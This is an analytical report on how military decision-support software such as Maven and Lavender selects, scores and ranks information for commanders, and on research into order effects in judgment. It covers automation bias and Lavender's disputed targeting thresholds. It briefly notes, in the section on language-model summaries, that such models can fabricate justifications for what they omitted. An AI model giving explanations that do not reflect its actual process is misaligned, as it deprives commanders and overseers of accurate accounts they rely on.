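# How software that ranks and displays information can shape military commanders' decisions under time pressure

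## How information reaches a commander, and what is in dispute

A military commander has the authority to order a force to act and answers for the result. Some decisions, such as where to send a reserve unit, are small and fast. Others, such as whether to move a campaign into its next phase, take weeks. Commanders see little of the ground themselves, so they depend on a headquarters staff of officers and soldiers, divided into sections such as intelligence, operations, plans and supply. The staff collects, checks and combines reports, then briefs the commander. Software now does a growing part of this work, and officials and academics disagree about how this affects commanders' decisions.

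In an invented case, a brigade of 4,000 soldiers holds one bank of a river with two bridges, and its commander has a single battalion in reserve. In one hour the headquarters receives 1,200 items, including radio messages from patrols, drone video clips, radar tracks, fuel returns and a telephone call from a mayor. At thirty seconds an item, one person would need ten hours to read them. Enemy tanks are moving, and the commander has twenty minutes to choose a bridge for the reserve. The commander receives a map and five sentences, all true, favoring the northern bridge. They leave out a patrol's remark that this bridge has a cracked pier and may not carry a tank, because a tired sergeant had passed it to the engineers as a repair job.

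### Selection before software

*The Operations Process* (2022), a chapter of the US Army's operations manual, describes the staff's job partly as "providing relevant information" and anticipating needs. Somebody therefore has to judge what is relevant before the commander sees it. Usually the commander settles part of that question in advance by giving the staff a list of facts to report at once, called commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs). US doctrine divides these into priority intelligence requirements, which concern the enemy and the surroundings, and friendly force information requirements, which concern the commander's own troops and their support. The brigade commander might have listed "enemy tanks within ten kilometres of either bridge" under the first heading and "reserve battalion short of fuel" under the second. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed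 Decision Making* quotes an Army planning manual as saying that a commander specifies the list for one operation and that it applies to no other commander.

In practice, the staff writes much of the list of critical information requirements that it later uses to filter information for the commander. Joint Staff J7's *Commander’s Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide from the training arm of the US Joint Staff that does not claim to state official policy, describes planners drafting the requirements alongside the plan. The intelligence section typically proposes the items about the enemy, the planning sections propose the items about friendly forces, and the commander approves the result.

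The guide's sample documents include detailed filters of this kind. One scheme sorts messages into four grades of urgency, from "flash" down to "routine". A "wake-up" table lists which officers to notify of which events outside the scheduled briefings. A major exchange of fire is reported to four senior posts, and a minor one to a single post. Lost contact with a command post counts as a serious incident after more than two hours. These rules work without a computer, and they put some information first and hold other information back.

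Human filters also fail. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) draws on several Army "warfighter" exercises and reports that staff processes often did not meet the information requirements behind the commander's decisions. Joint Staff J7 saw some operations centres stop tracking significant events before staff had finished the work those events required. Staff can also keep using outdated information requirements. The Army article on critical information describes a division that assessed its operation every day without deliberately revisiting the assumptions in its original plan. When its leaders ordered a review of the friendly-force requirements halfway through, the staff at first struggled to write new ones.

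These are observers' accounts without rates, so a reader cannot tell from them how often a staff loses a fact like the cracked pier. They do establish that the software should be compared with a tired staff working from a list, since no commander ever read everything.

### From map boards to Maven

Staffs traditionally tracked the situation by moving symbols for friendly and enemy units on a map by hand. The map's electronic successor, the common operational picture, is a shared display of relevant information, such as the positions of friendly and enemy forces, that several headquarters use at once. One example is the US Army's Command Post of the Future, which the 1st Cavalry Division first took to Baghdad in 2004. When one user moved an event on a map, it moved on every other user's map too, so both corrections and mistakes reached everyone immediately.

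A decision-support system is software that processes data and gives a person analyses, rankings or recommendations, leaving the decision to that person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees built by hand. They describe software that first assembles a coherent picture from scattered data, then generates, evaluates and ranks possible courses of action. Machine learning now lets developers train models on examples instead of writing every rule, and the models can pick out tanks in a video feed or names in an intercepted message.

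The best-known current case is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. It now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to the reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). A trade-press article, ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says demand for such systems is greatest at the operational level of war, the level of campaigns, where commanders must take in a great deal quickly and lives depend on their decisions.

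Suppose the brigade at the river has software of this kind. Data fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where. A drone clip of eleven vehicles, a radar track and a patrol's report of engine noise become one symbol, labelled "tank company, north road". Unbalanced reports produce an unbalanced estimate, and CSET warns that uneven sensor coverage skews the data. If both of the brigade's drones fly over the north road, the map will fill up in the north whatever is happening in the south.

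Ranking orders items by a computed score, so the tank alert comes first and the fuel return appears on the ninth page. Filtering hides items using a rule, a limit on how many the screen shows, or a threshold, which is the score above which the software shows or flags an item. If the threshold is 0.50 and the remark about the cracked pier scores 0.42, the remark stays in the database but doesn't appear on the screen. The commander could search for it, but would first have to suspect that it existed.

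Automation bias means relying on software more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice (the software marks a line of buses as hostile and the commander orders fire), and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert (the screen shows no warning about the southern bridge, so nobody looks there). Algorithm aversion means rejecting the software's correct advice in favour of one's own judgment, perhaps because it raised a false alarm the week before.

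Correcting too much trust in these systems can lead to too little. Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends training personnel in "a healthy portion of skepticism" towards them. Too much skepticism would lead a brigade to ignore correct alerts.

### The structure claim

The dispute is over three claims, about structure, opacity and integration, which could all be true. For example, a single picture could reduce confusion and also give its ordering of information more influence, because commanders would have no second screen to check it against.

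The structure claim is that the order, selection and display of information change what commanders decide even when the facts stay the same. Klaus writes that decision-support systems "will inevitably shape" decisions by how they process data, present information and propose courses of action. Wood and colleagues worry more narrowly that framing effects may undermine careful judgment.

Selection includes filtering, which leaves the database unchanged but affects which facts the commander knows. It would not be surprising if a commander who was never told about the cracked pier chose the wrong bridge. The harder part of the claim is that people who have all the same facts can still decide differently. An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the sequence in which the same evidence arrives. A framing effect is a change caused only by how the same facts are worded or drawn, such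 as saying that a bridge has a seven in ten chance of holding rather than a three in ten chance of falling.

The best test of whether the display of information shapes commanders' decisions is to give two groups of serving officers the same reports under time pressure, but in a different order or form for each group. A consistent difference in their choices would support the claim. The claim would be weaker if the groups chose alike, if only their stated confidence differed, or if experienced officers showed no effect. Wood and colleagues base their point about framing on Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, which is a work of general psychology, so experiments are needed to establish whether it applies to commanders.

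The claim also probably applies less to senior commanders' major decisions. Joint Staff J7 observes that the information behind those decisions will probably come less from the operations floor than from conversations and longer assessments. If the arrangement of a screen matters, it should matter most in fast decisions like the one at the river.

### The opacity claim

According to the opacity claim, commanders may be unable to understand why the software showed them one thing and left out another, or unable to challenge it. Klaus traces the problem of understanding to machine-learning models, such as image-recognition neural networks, whose workings even specialists find hard to inspect. Even a commander who knows exactly how a threshold works may be unable to challenge the output because there is no time to check what falls below it. Klaus also expects social pressure against checking,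 because once a headquarters gets used to the machine's pace, an officer who stops to check a result holds everyone up.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) go further in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, arguing that automation bias replaces judgment with deference and, over time, erodes the trained intuition a commander would need in order to object at all. They reason from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and predict a loss of skill but do not measure one. GZERO Media relays a more concrete example from Manson of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This secondhand account of one soldier, a targeter rather than a commander, shows that the habit can form but not how common it is.

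The commander at the river could not see the sergeant's reasoning either, but could have asked him what he had left out. Whether a commander can ask the equivalent of software depends on the software. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another, and their examples support this. The software company Palantir says that users of its MetaConstellation platform can set their own rules for automatic notifications. A commander can read and dispute such a rule, but the score a neural network gives to a video frame includes nothing comparable to read.

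A researcher could test the opacity claim by planting a known error or omission in the display and measuring how often commanders notice it, find what is missing, and overrule the display before time runs out. If they do so about as often as with an ordinary staff briefing, the claim is much weaker. If they can explain the software well and still miss the error, better explanations are the wrong remedy.

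### The integration claim

Defenders of systems like Maven claim that one integrated picture causes less confusion than the many separate systems that came before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). (The Pentagon has since renamed his office the Super Intelligence Office, according to a November notice on Newsroom America.) His stated aim, according to ExecutiveGov, is a "golden thread" that runs from sensor data to the decision.

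The brigade example shows why a combined system appeals to people who have worked without one. With separate systems, one soldier watches the radar, another watches the drone feed, and a third takes the patrols' calls. If all three report the same eleven vehicles on the north road, a hurried commander may think there are thirty-three.

Counting retired systems does not measure confusion, though. Better measures would be how often officers in the same headquarters disagree about where the enemy is, how long they take to answer a simple question, and how many decisions rest on a wrong or duplicated report. A direct test would be to put comparable staffs through the same scenario, giving some a single picture of the battlefield and others several separate ones.

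Even if integration clearly reduced disagreement, it could make errors harder to notice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who all work from a shared model lose the variety of views that lets them recognise what the model cannot. Two screens that contradict each other prompt somebody to ask why, but fusion may resolve the contradiction before anyone sees it. A trial of integration therefore has to count wrong decisions as well as measure confusion, because a staff could agree on the wrong bridge.

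## How software selects and ranks what is shown

Software like the river brigade's reduces 1,200 items to one screen in several steps. It collects feeds, matches reports to objects, scores them, drops those below a threshold, ranks the rest and cuts the list to fit. Real products merge or repeat some of these steps. Each step follows a rule that someone has set, often an engineer or intelligence manager the commander has never met, and any step can lose a fact the commander needs.

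The public evidence about how Maven handles these steps is uneven. The fullest account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, Katrina Manson's reporting and unpublished documents from Palantir, the main software contractor. Maven is the whole Pentagon programme, which includes models that recognise objects in images. Maven Smart System is the platform that displays those models' detections together with many other feeds.

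### Collecting feeds and matching reports

The software can select only from the information it receives. A brigade's radar tracks arrive automatically, but someone has to type in what a mayor reports by telephone. Commanders and collection managers (the staff who assign sensors to tasks) decide where drones and satellites look, and administrators decide which databases to connect. On the map, a road that no drone has flown over can look the same as one where a drone search found nothing.

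Manson's count of 179 feeds is for the version of Maven Smart System that US Central Command used in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Other commands may connect different feeds, so two headquarters can use the same software with different data.

Software also selects who sees an item. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, one Maven feature tracks the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners and automatically sends releasable products to their networks. An allied officer at the river might therefore see fewer items on the map than an American officer in the next tent, with no sign that any were missing.

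The case for using software to search drone and satellite images is that people often did not review them at all. Even a model that misses one tank in ten can find tanks in images that nobody would otherwise check. CSIS reports that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

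Automation may soon also influence where sensors point. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, plans a service that continuously offers options to its collection managers. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists satellite availability, standing needs and "dynamic events" as the inputs. If earlier detections count as events, a road with many detections could attract more satellite passes, which could produce more detections. A road with few detections could then continue to show few because satellites passed over it less often, even if enemy forces were using it.

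After receiving reports, the software has to work out which ones describe the same object. A simple rule might join two reports if they describe the same type of vehicle within 300 metres and two minutes of each other. One tank company can appear twice on the map if the permitted distance is too small. A distance that is too large can merge two companies driving close together into one symbol, and the commander may then send a single battalion against a force twice the size shown. Engineers would normally choose these distances while building the system, long before anyone knows where the brigade will fight.

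CSIS describes Maven Smart System as fusing all available sources on one map, but does not explain how the software resolves disagreements between sources. To check whether a symbol labeled "tank company, north road" is based on three sensors or one, an officer would need to open the symbol, and this would work only if the display keeps the original reports attached.

### Scores and thresholds

A score is a number that a program assigns to an item. Some scores estimate how likely it is that a shape is a tank, and others estimate how much the tank matters. A clearly identified tank without fuel may matter less than a blurred shape beside a bridge. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse because both can appear on a screen as 0.9.

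Maven's documented scoring mostly concerns identification. NGA describes models that detect, identify and characterise objects in images and video, then pass the detections to other platforms. *Maven Overview* (2026), from the contractor Everforth ECS, advertises a similar web tool that takes in data, runs models to produce detections and exports them into a unit's existing software. CSIS reports that a potential target in live video appears inside a yellow box, and a person then checks the label.

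That check works better against false alarms than against misses. An analyst can delete a yellow box drawn around a bus, but a tank the model missed has no box, so the analyst would have to notice it unaided in footage the software was supposed to spare people from watching. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour, but cites no error rates. NGA's page lists models that "meet or exceed human detection" among the programme's achievements or aims, also without giving figures.

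The people who label training images strongly influence these scores. They mark thousands of pictures as "tank" or "truck", and the model learns to reproduce their categories. If nobody labelled bridge-laying vehicles separately, the software may report the enemy's bridging unit as a row of trucks. NGA's page cites a news report that the agency planned to buy more than $700 million worth of labelling, which gives an idea of how much human judgment goes into the work before commanders see a result.

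A model can also give inaccurate scores because the surroundings have changed. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in aerial images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. In the brigade's case, a model that learned to recognise tanks in a desert might give a tank under riverside trees a score of only 0.42 because of the trees, even though the tank is just as dangerous there.

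One remedy is to train models closer to the fighting. Defense One (2025) reported that an NGA official had described a system in testing that lets troops build their own detection models using data from drones and hand-held sensors. Local models should suit local terrain better, but they would be trained on less data, and neighbouring units' models might score the same vehicle differently.

The software then shows the reports that score above a threshold and hides the rest. Suppose that 1,000 reports reach the brigade and 50 of them are important. A filter that passes 90% of the important reports and 5% of the others shows 45 important reports and hides five. It also shows about 48 unimportant ones, so nearly half of the roughly 93 reports shown are important.

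Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described. The other two rows use invented catch rates for a stricter and a looser setting of the same software.

| Setting | Important reports caught | Others wrongly passed | Items shown | Important reports hidden | Reading time at 30 seconds an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 1% | about 40 | 20 | 20 minutes |
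| Middle | 90% | 5% | about 93 | 5 | 46 minutes |
| Loose | 98% | 20% | 239 | 1 | 2 hours |

One person with twenty minutes to choose a bridge can finish reading only the strict list, which omits 20 of the 50 reports that matter. Several people could divide up a longer list, but someone would then have to choose which findings to pass on, which filters the reports a second time. The right setting depends on how many people are reading, how long they have, and how much harm a missed report would do compared with half a minute spent on an irrelevant one.

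The same setting also gives different results from hour to hour as the number of important reports changes. If only five of the 1,000 reports matter, the middle filter still shows about 54, of which four or five are important. An officer who finds fewer than one useful report in ten will probably start to skim.

It is also hard to check what the filter hides. The five important reports are among about 907 hidden ones. An officer who opened 100 of those at random would have about a 56% chance of finding none of the five, and could wrongly conclude that the filter was safe. A better test is to feed in reports whose importance the staff already knows and count how many reach the screen.

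Neither CSIS nor NGA publishes Maven's thresholds or identifies who sets them. Both may vary by tool, since each could in principle apply its own cut-off. NGA's director said in 2025 that NGA Maven reached 20,000 users through more than 35 tools (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of how effectively NGA had integrated Maven (DoD OIG, *Project Announcement*, 2024), but the notice contains no findings.

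CSET recommends that commanders decide when and where their forces may use such software, and that forces prepare to adapt its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Commanders can adapt a setting only if the software lets them change it and somebody can explain its drawbacks, for example that the strict list will probably miss two in five important reports.

### Ranking and the size of the screen

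Ninety-three items do not fit on one screen, so the software has to put them in order. A common method scores each item on several qualities, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that quality counts, and adds the results.

Suppose four items pass the brigade's threshold. Each has invented scores from 0 to 1 for threat, confidence (how sure the software is) and recency (how new the report is). One headquarters gives threat a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, so one item, armour near the bridge, scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.80. Another headquarters gives the 0.6 weight to confidence instead.

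| Item | Threat | Confidence | Recency | Total when threat counts most | Total when confidence counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armour near a bridge | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Civilian convoy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Artillery | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Fuel shortage | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Both headquarters have the same four reports with the same scores, but the screen may have room for only three. In that case, the headquarters that favours threat sees the armour, artillery and fuel shortage, but not the convoy. The one that favours confidence sees the fuel shortage, convoy and artillery, but not the armour. The first commander might then shell a road with civilians on it, and the second might send the reserve to refuel while tanks approach the bridge.

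With the weight on recency fixed at 0.2, the convoy drops off the screen when the weight on threat is above about 0.32, and the armour drops off when it is below. An engineer who lowered the threat weight from 0.33 to 0.31 during a routine update would replace the armour with the convoy on the commander's screen, and might reasonably consider the update too minor to announce.

Weighting confidence heavily also tends to move news about friendly forces up the ranking and news about the enemy down, a bias that neither commander chose. A brigade knows its own fuel state almost exactly because its units report it, while the enemy tries to hide its tanks. Weighting threat heavily creates a different problem. The convoy scores 0.2 because it poses little danger to the brigade, but the formula has no term for the great danger the brigade may pose to the convoy.

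Other formulas rank the reports differently. Multiplying threat by confidence puts artillery first with 0.56, then the fuel shortage with 0.45, the armour with 0.36 and the convoy with 0.18. A staff could instead reserve a row for any report of civilians near a planned target, whatever its score, much as a commander's critical information requirements override the normal flow of reports. In the headquarters that favours threat, the reserved row would return the convoy to the screen and remove the fuel shortage. Unless the screen is made larger, someone still has to choose which reports to leave out.

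More is publicly known about how Maven ranks weapons than about how it ranks reports. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft and other assets for a strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a target the software has detected and compares the available assets by time to strike, distance and fuel needs. CSIS says the same interface also shows civilian populations, but it does not describe them as part of the ranking.

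NGA says that Maven has helped to direct analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" in near real time. This is a form of prioritising that depends on what counts as "abnormal", which the agency's page does not define. If the software compares today's traffic with last month's, for example, a convoy that moves every morning would look normal even on a day when it carried ammunition.

Cutting the list is the least technical step, but it can hide the most items. Even if the software ranked the brigade's 93 items perfectly, a page with twenty rows would leave 25 of the 45 important ones for later pages. The interface designer chooses the number of rows, and users narrow the view further by zooming in or switching off a map layer. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision-support systems that Arthur Holland Michel prepared for the International Committee of the Red Cross,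 describes a case where such a gap would be serious, in which a tool fails to display intelligence about civilian buildings near a proposed target. He also warns of cascading errors, in which a small failure early in a fast process affects every later step.

### What a staff can inspect

How thoroughly an officer can check these steps depends on whether the software applies a rule that people wrote, applies a rule that a model learned, or shows a summary that a language model produced.

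Hand-written rules are the easiest to inspect. Holland Michel's example in the ICRC report is a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone with the formula can check it. The brigade's rule might be to show any vehicle report within ten kilometres of a bridge, and a commander who wants a wider radius can ask for fifteen.

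Rule-based software becomes harder to understand as rules are added. Holland Michel cites research on systems from the 1980s that became impossible to maintain once developers had added too many rules. An officer can read each of 3,000 rules and still not be able to predict their combined effect. Rules also do not cover situations their writers did not foresee, which is a major reason for using machine learning.

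A learned score is harder to explain than one calculated from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers can inspect the training data, list the inputs and measure how often the model errs on examples with known answers, but they usually cannot point to a written rule that explains why a particular shape scored 0.42. In its comments on the report, the ICRC notes that a machine-learning system may in effect write its own assumptions instead of using ones written by a programmer.

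Holland Michel adds that learned systems may give different outputs for the same input. This applies more to language models, which often choose words partly at random, than to image classifiers, which normally give the same picture the same score. However, a classifier's score can change without an obvious reason when the picture is slightly different or the model has been retrained.

Outsiders can inspect even less. Probasco and colleagues reviewed military decision-support products but acknowledged that they did not know exactly how each one worked. They advise commanders to ask instead which tasks the developers have tested the system on. A tool that calculates what ground a sniper can see from a given point does one job, and testers can check its answers against the actual terrain. They contrast this tool with demonstrations of an all-purpose assistant that identifies units, analyses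 intelligence, writes plans and sends commands to vehicles. Such an assistant is hard to test on everything users might ask of it.

That assistant relies on a large language model, which generates text by predicting likely continuations. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns across time. Palantir's documents describe tools that let Maven users analyse documents they upload, consult AI assistants and build their own functions without writing code. A staff officer who builds a function to "summarise threats to the bridges" has created a filter, perhaps without realising it.

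A summary is easy to read but hard to audit. The officer can compare it with the original reports if there is time, but it does not come with a list of omitted facts and their scores. If the summary leaves out the cracked pier, nobody can lower a threshold to restore it. The officer can ask the model why it left the pier out, but the answer is more generated text and may not describe how the model produced the summary. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications, so a plausible answer would not establish why the pier was omitted.

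The model that writes the summaries can also change. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude powered the language functions in Maven Smart System when a contract dispute began in 2026, and the Pentagon then told its vendors to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work. CSIS found it unclear which company's model, if any, would replace it. A different model may emphasize different parts of the same reports, and officers who had learned what the old summaries tended to omit would have to learn what the new ones leave out.

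Combining these methods makes the software even harder to inspect. In the ICRC report, Holland Michel points out that one complex system can merge several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into a single output. The officer then only decides whether to trust the result. A good explanation of the final ranking would not help much if the error occurred three steps earlier, when the software matched reports.

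### Lavender and the choice of a threshold

The public evidence about Maven doesn't show who sets its thresholds or how they change under pressure. Testimony about Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza, covers both points, but the military disputes much of it.

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

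People then chose the rating at which someone became a potential target. The magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which a colonel who led a military data science centre said of such a system, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He stressed that people make the final decisions.

A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that during the war, the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough high-rated targets, under constant pressure to supply more. He said the number of potential human targets peaked at 37,000 and depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army used a broader definition, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

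Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". Raising the threshold would not reliably correct this kind of error, because a model trained on those labels may rate such workers highly. The officers also described mistaken matches, such as a man who shared a militant's name and nickname, or one who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

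The sources said that the army approved general use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. If that rate had held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them would have had no affiliation with Hamas. But the rate may not have held, because people who qualify only after the threshold is lowered resemble known militants less closely than those at the top of the list. A check at one threshold is therefore weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one.

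In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. The IDF also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

That denial is hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture. It also conflicts with a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, in which three people familiar with the systems said that Lavender gave each person a score for likely membership. A database can hold scores, so part of the disagreement may be about what to call the system. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets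 on a large scale.

Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the results. B. told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man. The Post's sources gave times from three minutes to five hours. Two of them said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any confirmation, and another person said that at times the only check was the target's sex.

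In a later academic account, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) judge the IDF more favorably than this evidence supports. They write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. They cite the Post investigation, which is evidence against the idea that every check took seconds but also describes cases with almost no check.

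Their point about commanders is compatible with B.'s account. In both, people decided how much error to accept, and the software applied that decision to a very large number of names. But B. is the main source for the claim that the threshold fell on slow days, and no public record gives its actual values. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI, a British defence think tank, judges in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

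Senior Israeli commanders may also have had trouble testing the software's predictions. Former officials told the Post that an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones, according to the NZ Herald's version of the article. One former official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew the difference. A commander reading such a report could not tell whether a name came from an informant or had only scored above the threshold.

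## How order, wording and display change a judgment

Researchers have tested whether presentation alone changes a judgment by giving people the same facts in a different order, wording or visual form. The research on order is the most exact, because psychologists have a simple mathematical model that predicts how much a judgment should change.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out the model in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). It treats a belief as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). As each report comes in, the person adjusts their current belief, called the anchor, up or down. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the model's predictions depend mainly on the assumption that the same unfavourable report lowers a high anchor more than a low one.

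Suppose the river commander is judging whether the northern bridge will hold a tank. B is the current belief that it will, f is the strength of a favourable report, and u is the strength of an unfavourable one. Both strengths lie between 0 and 1.

- After a favourable report, the new belief is B + f × (1 − B). The report closes part of the gap between the current belief and certainty.
- After an unfavourable report, the new belief is B − u × B. The report removes part of the current belief.

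The full model also multiplies each strength by the person's sensitivity to that kind of evidence, which is 1 for both kinds here.

A commander starts with a belief of 0.5 that a bridge is sound and receives two reports, each of strength 0.5. An engineer's photograph shows a sound bridge, and a patrol reports a crack.

| Order | Starting belief | After the first report | After the second report |
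|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, then crack | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Crack, then photograph | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

If the commander will use any bridge that is more likely than not to hold, the tanks cross only in the second case. The crack lowers the belief by 0.375 when it comes second, because it removes half of 0.75, but by only 0.25 when it comes first, because it removes half of 0.5. Psychologists call this extra weight on late evidence a recency effect, and extra weight on early evidence a primacy effect.

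If a commander starts with belief B and sees a favourable report of strength f before an unfavourable one of strength u, the final belief is (B + f(1 − B))(1 − u). If the favourable report comes last, the final belief is B(1 − u) + f(1 − B(1 − u)). The second result is higher by f × u, whatever the starting belief. The order therefore changes the final belief by only 0.04 when both reports have a strength of 0.2, but by 0.64 when both have a strength of 0.8. Order should matter most when two convincing reports contradict each other.

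Experiments support this part of the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that recency, the tendency to give later evidence more weight, was stronger when the conflicting items differed more in value. The effect persisted after participants received training meant to help them understand the task.

The model predicts no order effect when people revise their judgment after each report and all the reports point the same way (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*). For example, two favourable reports with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 raise the commander's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 in either order.

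Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the same answer whichever order the reports arrive in, even when they conflict. A report that raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.75 triples the odds, and one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25 divides them by three. If the two reports are independent, they cancel out and the commander should end at 0.5. The person in the model ends 0.125 too low or 0.125 too high, depending only on which report came last.

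### When early evidence dominates

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that people who revise their belief after each of a few conflicting reports will give more weight to the later ones (recency). People who read a short set of simple items and give one judgment at the end should give more weight to the early ones (primacy), because they form an impression from the first item and then make a single adjustment, usually too small, for all the rest. Long series should also favour early evidence, because readers tire and each new item changes their belief less than the one before. Complicated items are hard to hold in mind together, so people revise as they read, and recency should return even when they are asked for a judgment only at the end.

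These conditions make it hard to say in general which position on a screen has the most influence. An alert feed that interrupts an officer with one report at a time should favour the latest report. A page of five short sentences, like the one the river commander received, should favour the first. The effect of a ranked list is harder to predict. The top item may anchor the officer's judgment, or an officer who revises that judgment after each line may give more weight to the last item read, and any items the officer doesn't reach have no influence.

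Army intelligence analysts tended to keep their early judgments in a study by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*. The analysts received a realistic battlefield scenario and said which route the enemy would probably take and how confident they were. They then received three updates, each with some reports that supported their first answer and some that contradicted it, and gave more weight to the supporting reports. The study does not isolate the effect of order, because the analysts had committed to an answer before the updates arrived, and people may defend a choice they have made more strongly than an impression. But headquarters work in much the same way, making an early assessment that later reports have to overturn.

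Doctors showed the opposite tendency. *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996) reports an experiment in which family physicians read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, new neurological symptoms and a normal brain scan. They then estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. They thought the ischaemic attack less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case than when it came at the beginning. The effect appeared even when physicians gave only one estimate at the end, which the model allows for when the material is as complicated as a medical case. It also appeared among both more and less experienced physicians, which suggests that professional experience does not remove order effects.

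### Air-defence officers

The closest thing to a direct military test involved the Patriot, a US missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its officers watch radar tracks, judge whether each aircraft is friendly or hostile, and decide whether to engage it. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested Patriot officers on Army simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the order in which the same information appeared changed how the officers identified aircraft and which engagement actions they took.

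This result matters more for the structure claim than most laboratory findings because the officers were doing their own job on familiar equipment, and the sequence affected their actions as well as their beliefs. The effect occurred only "under certain conditions" and did not change every judgment, so the experiment shows that trained officers can be susceptible to order effects but not that they always are.

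In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, Adelman describes later research with the same kind of officers that complicated the explanation. Both individuals and two-person teams drew different conclusions from the same information when its order changed. Sometimes the early information dominated and sometimes the late information did, depending on whether the officers could explain away the most recent item.

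Suppose an aircraft answers an electronic identity check correctly and later strays from its safe corridor. An officer who attributes the detour to a storm will keep the first impression that the aircraft is friendly. If the aircraft instead starts jamming the radar, the officer can think of no innocent explanation and will let the later evidence override the identity check. In both cases the officer interprets each report in light of the others, which the two rules of the belief-adjustment model leave out. A designer who moved the most important report to the end of a sequence to give it more weight might therefore find that officers explained it away.

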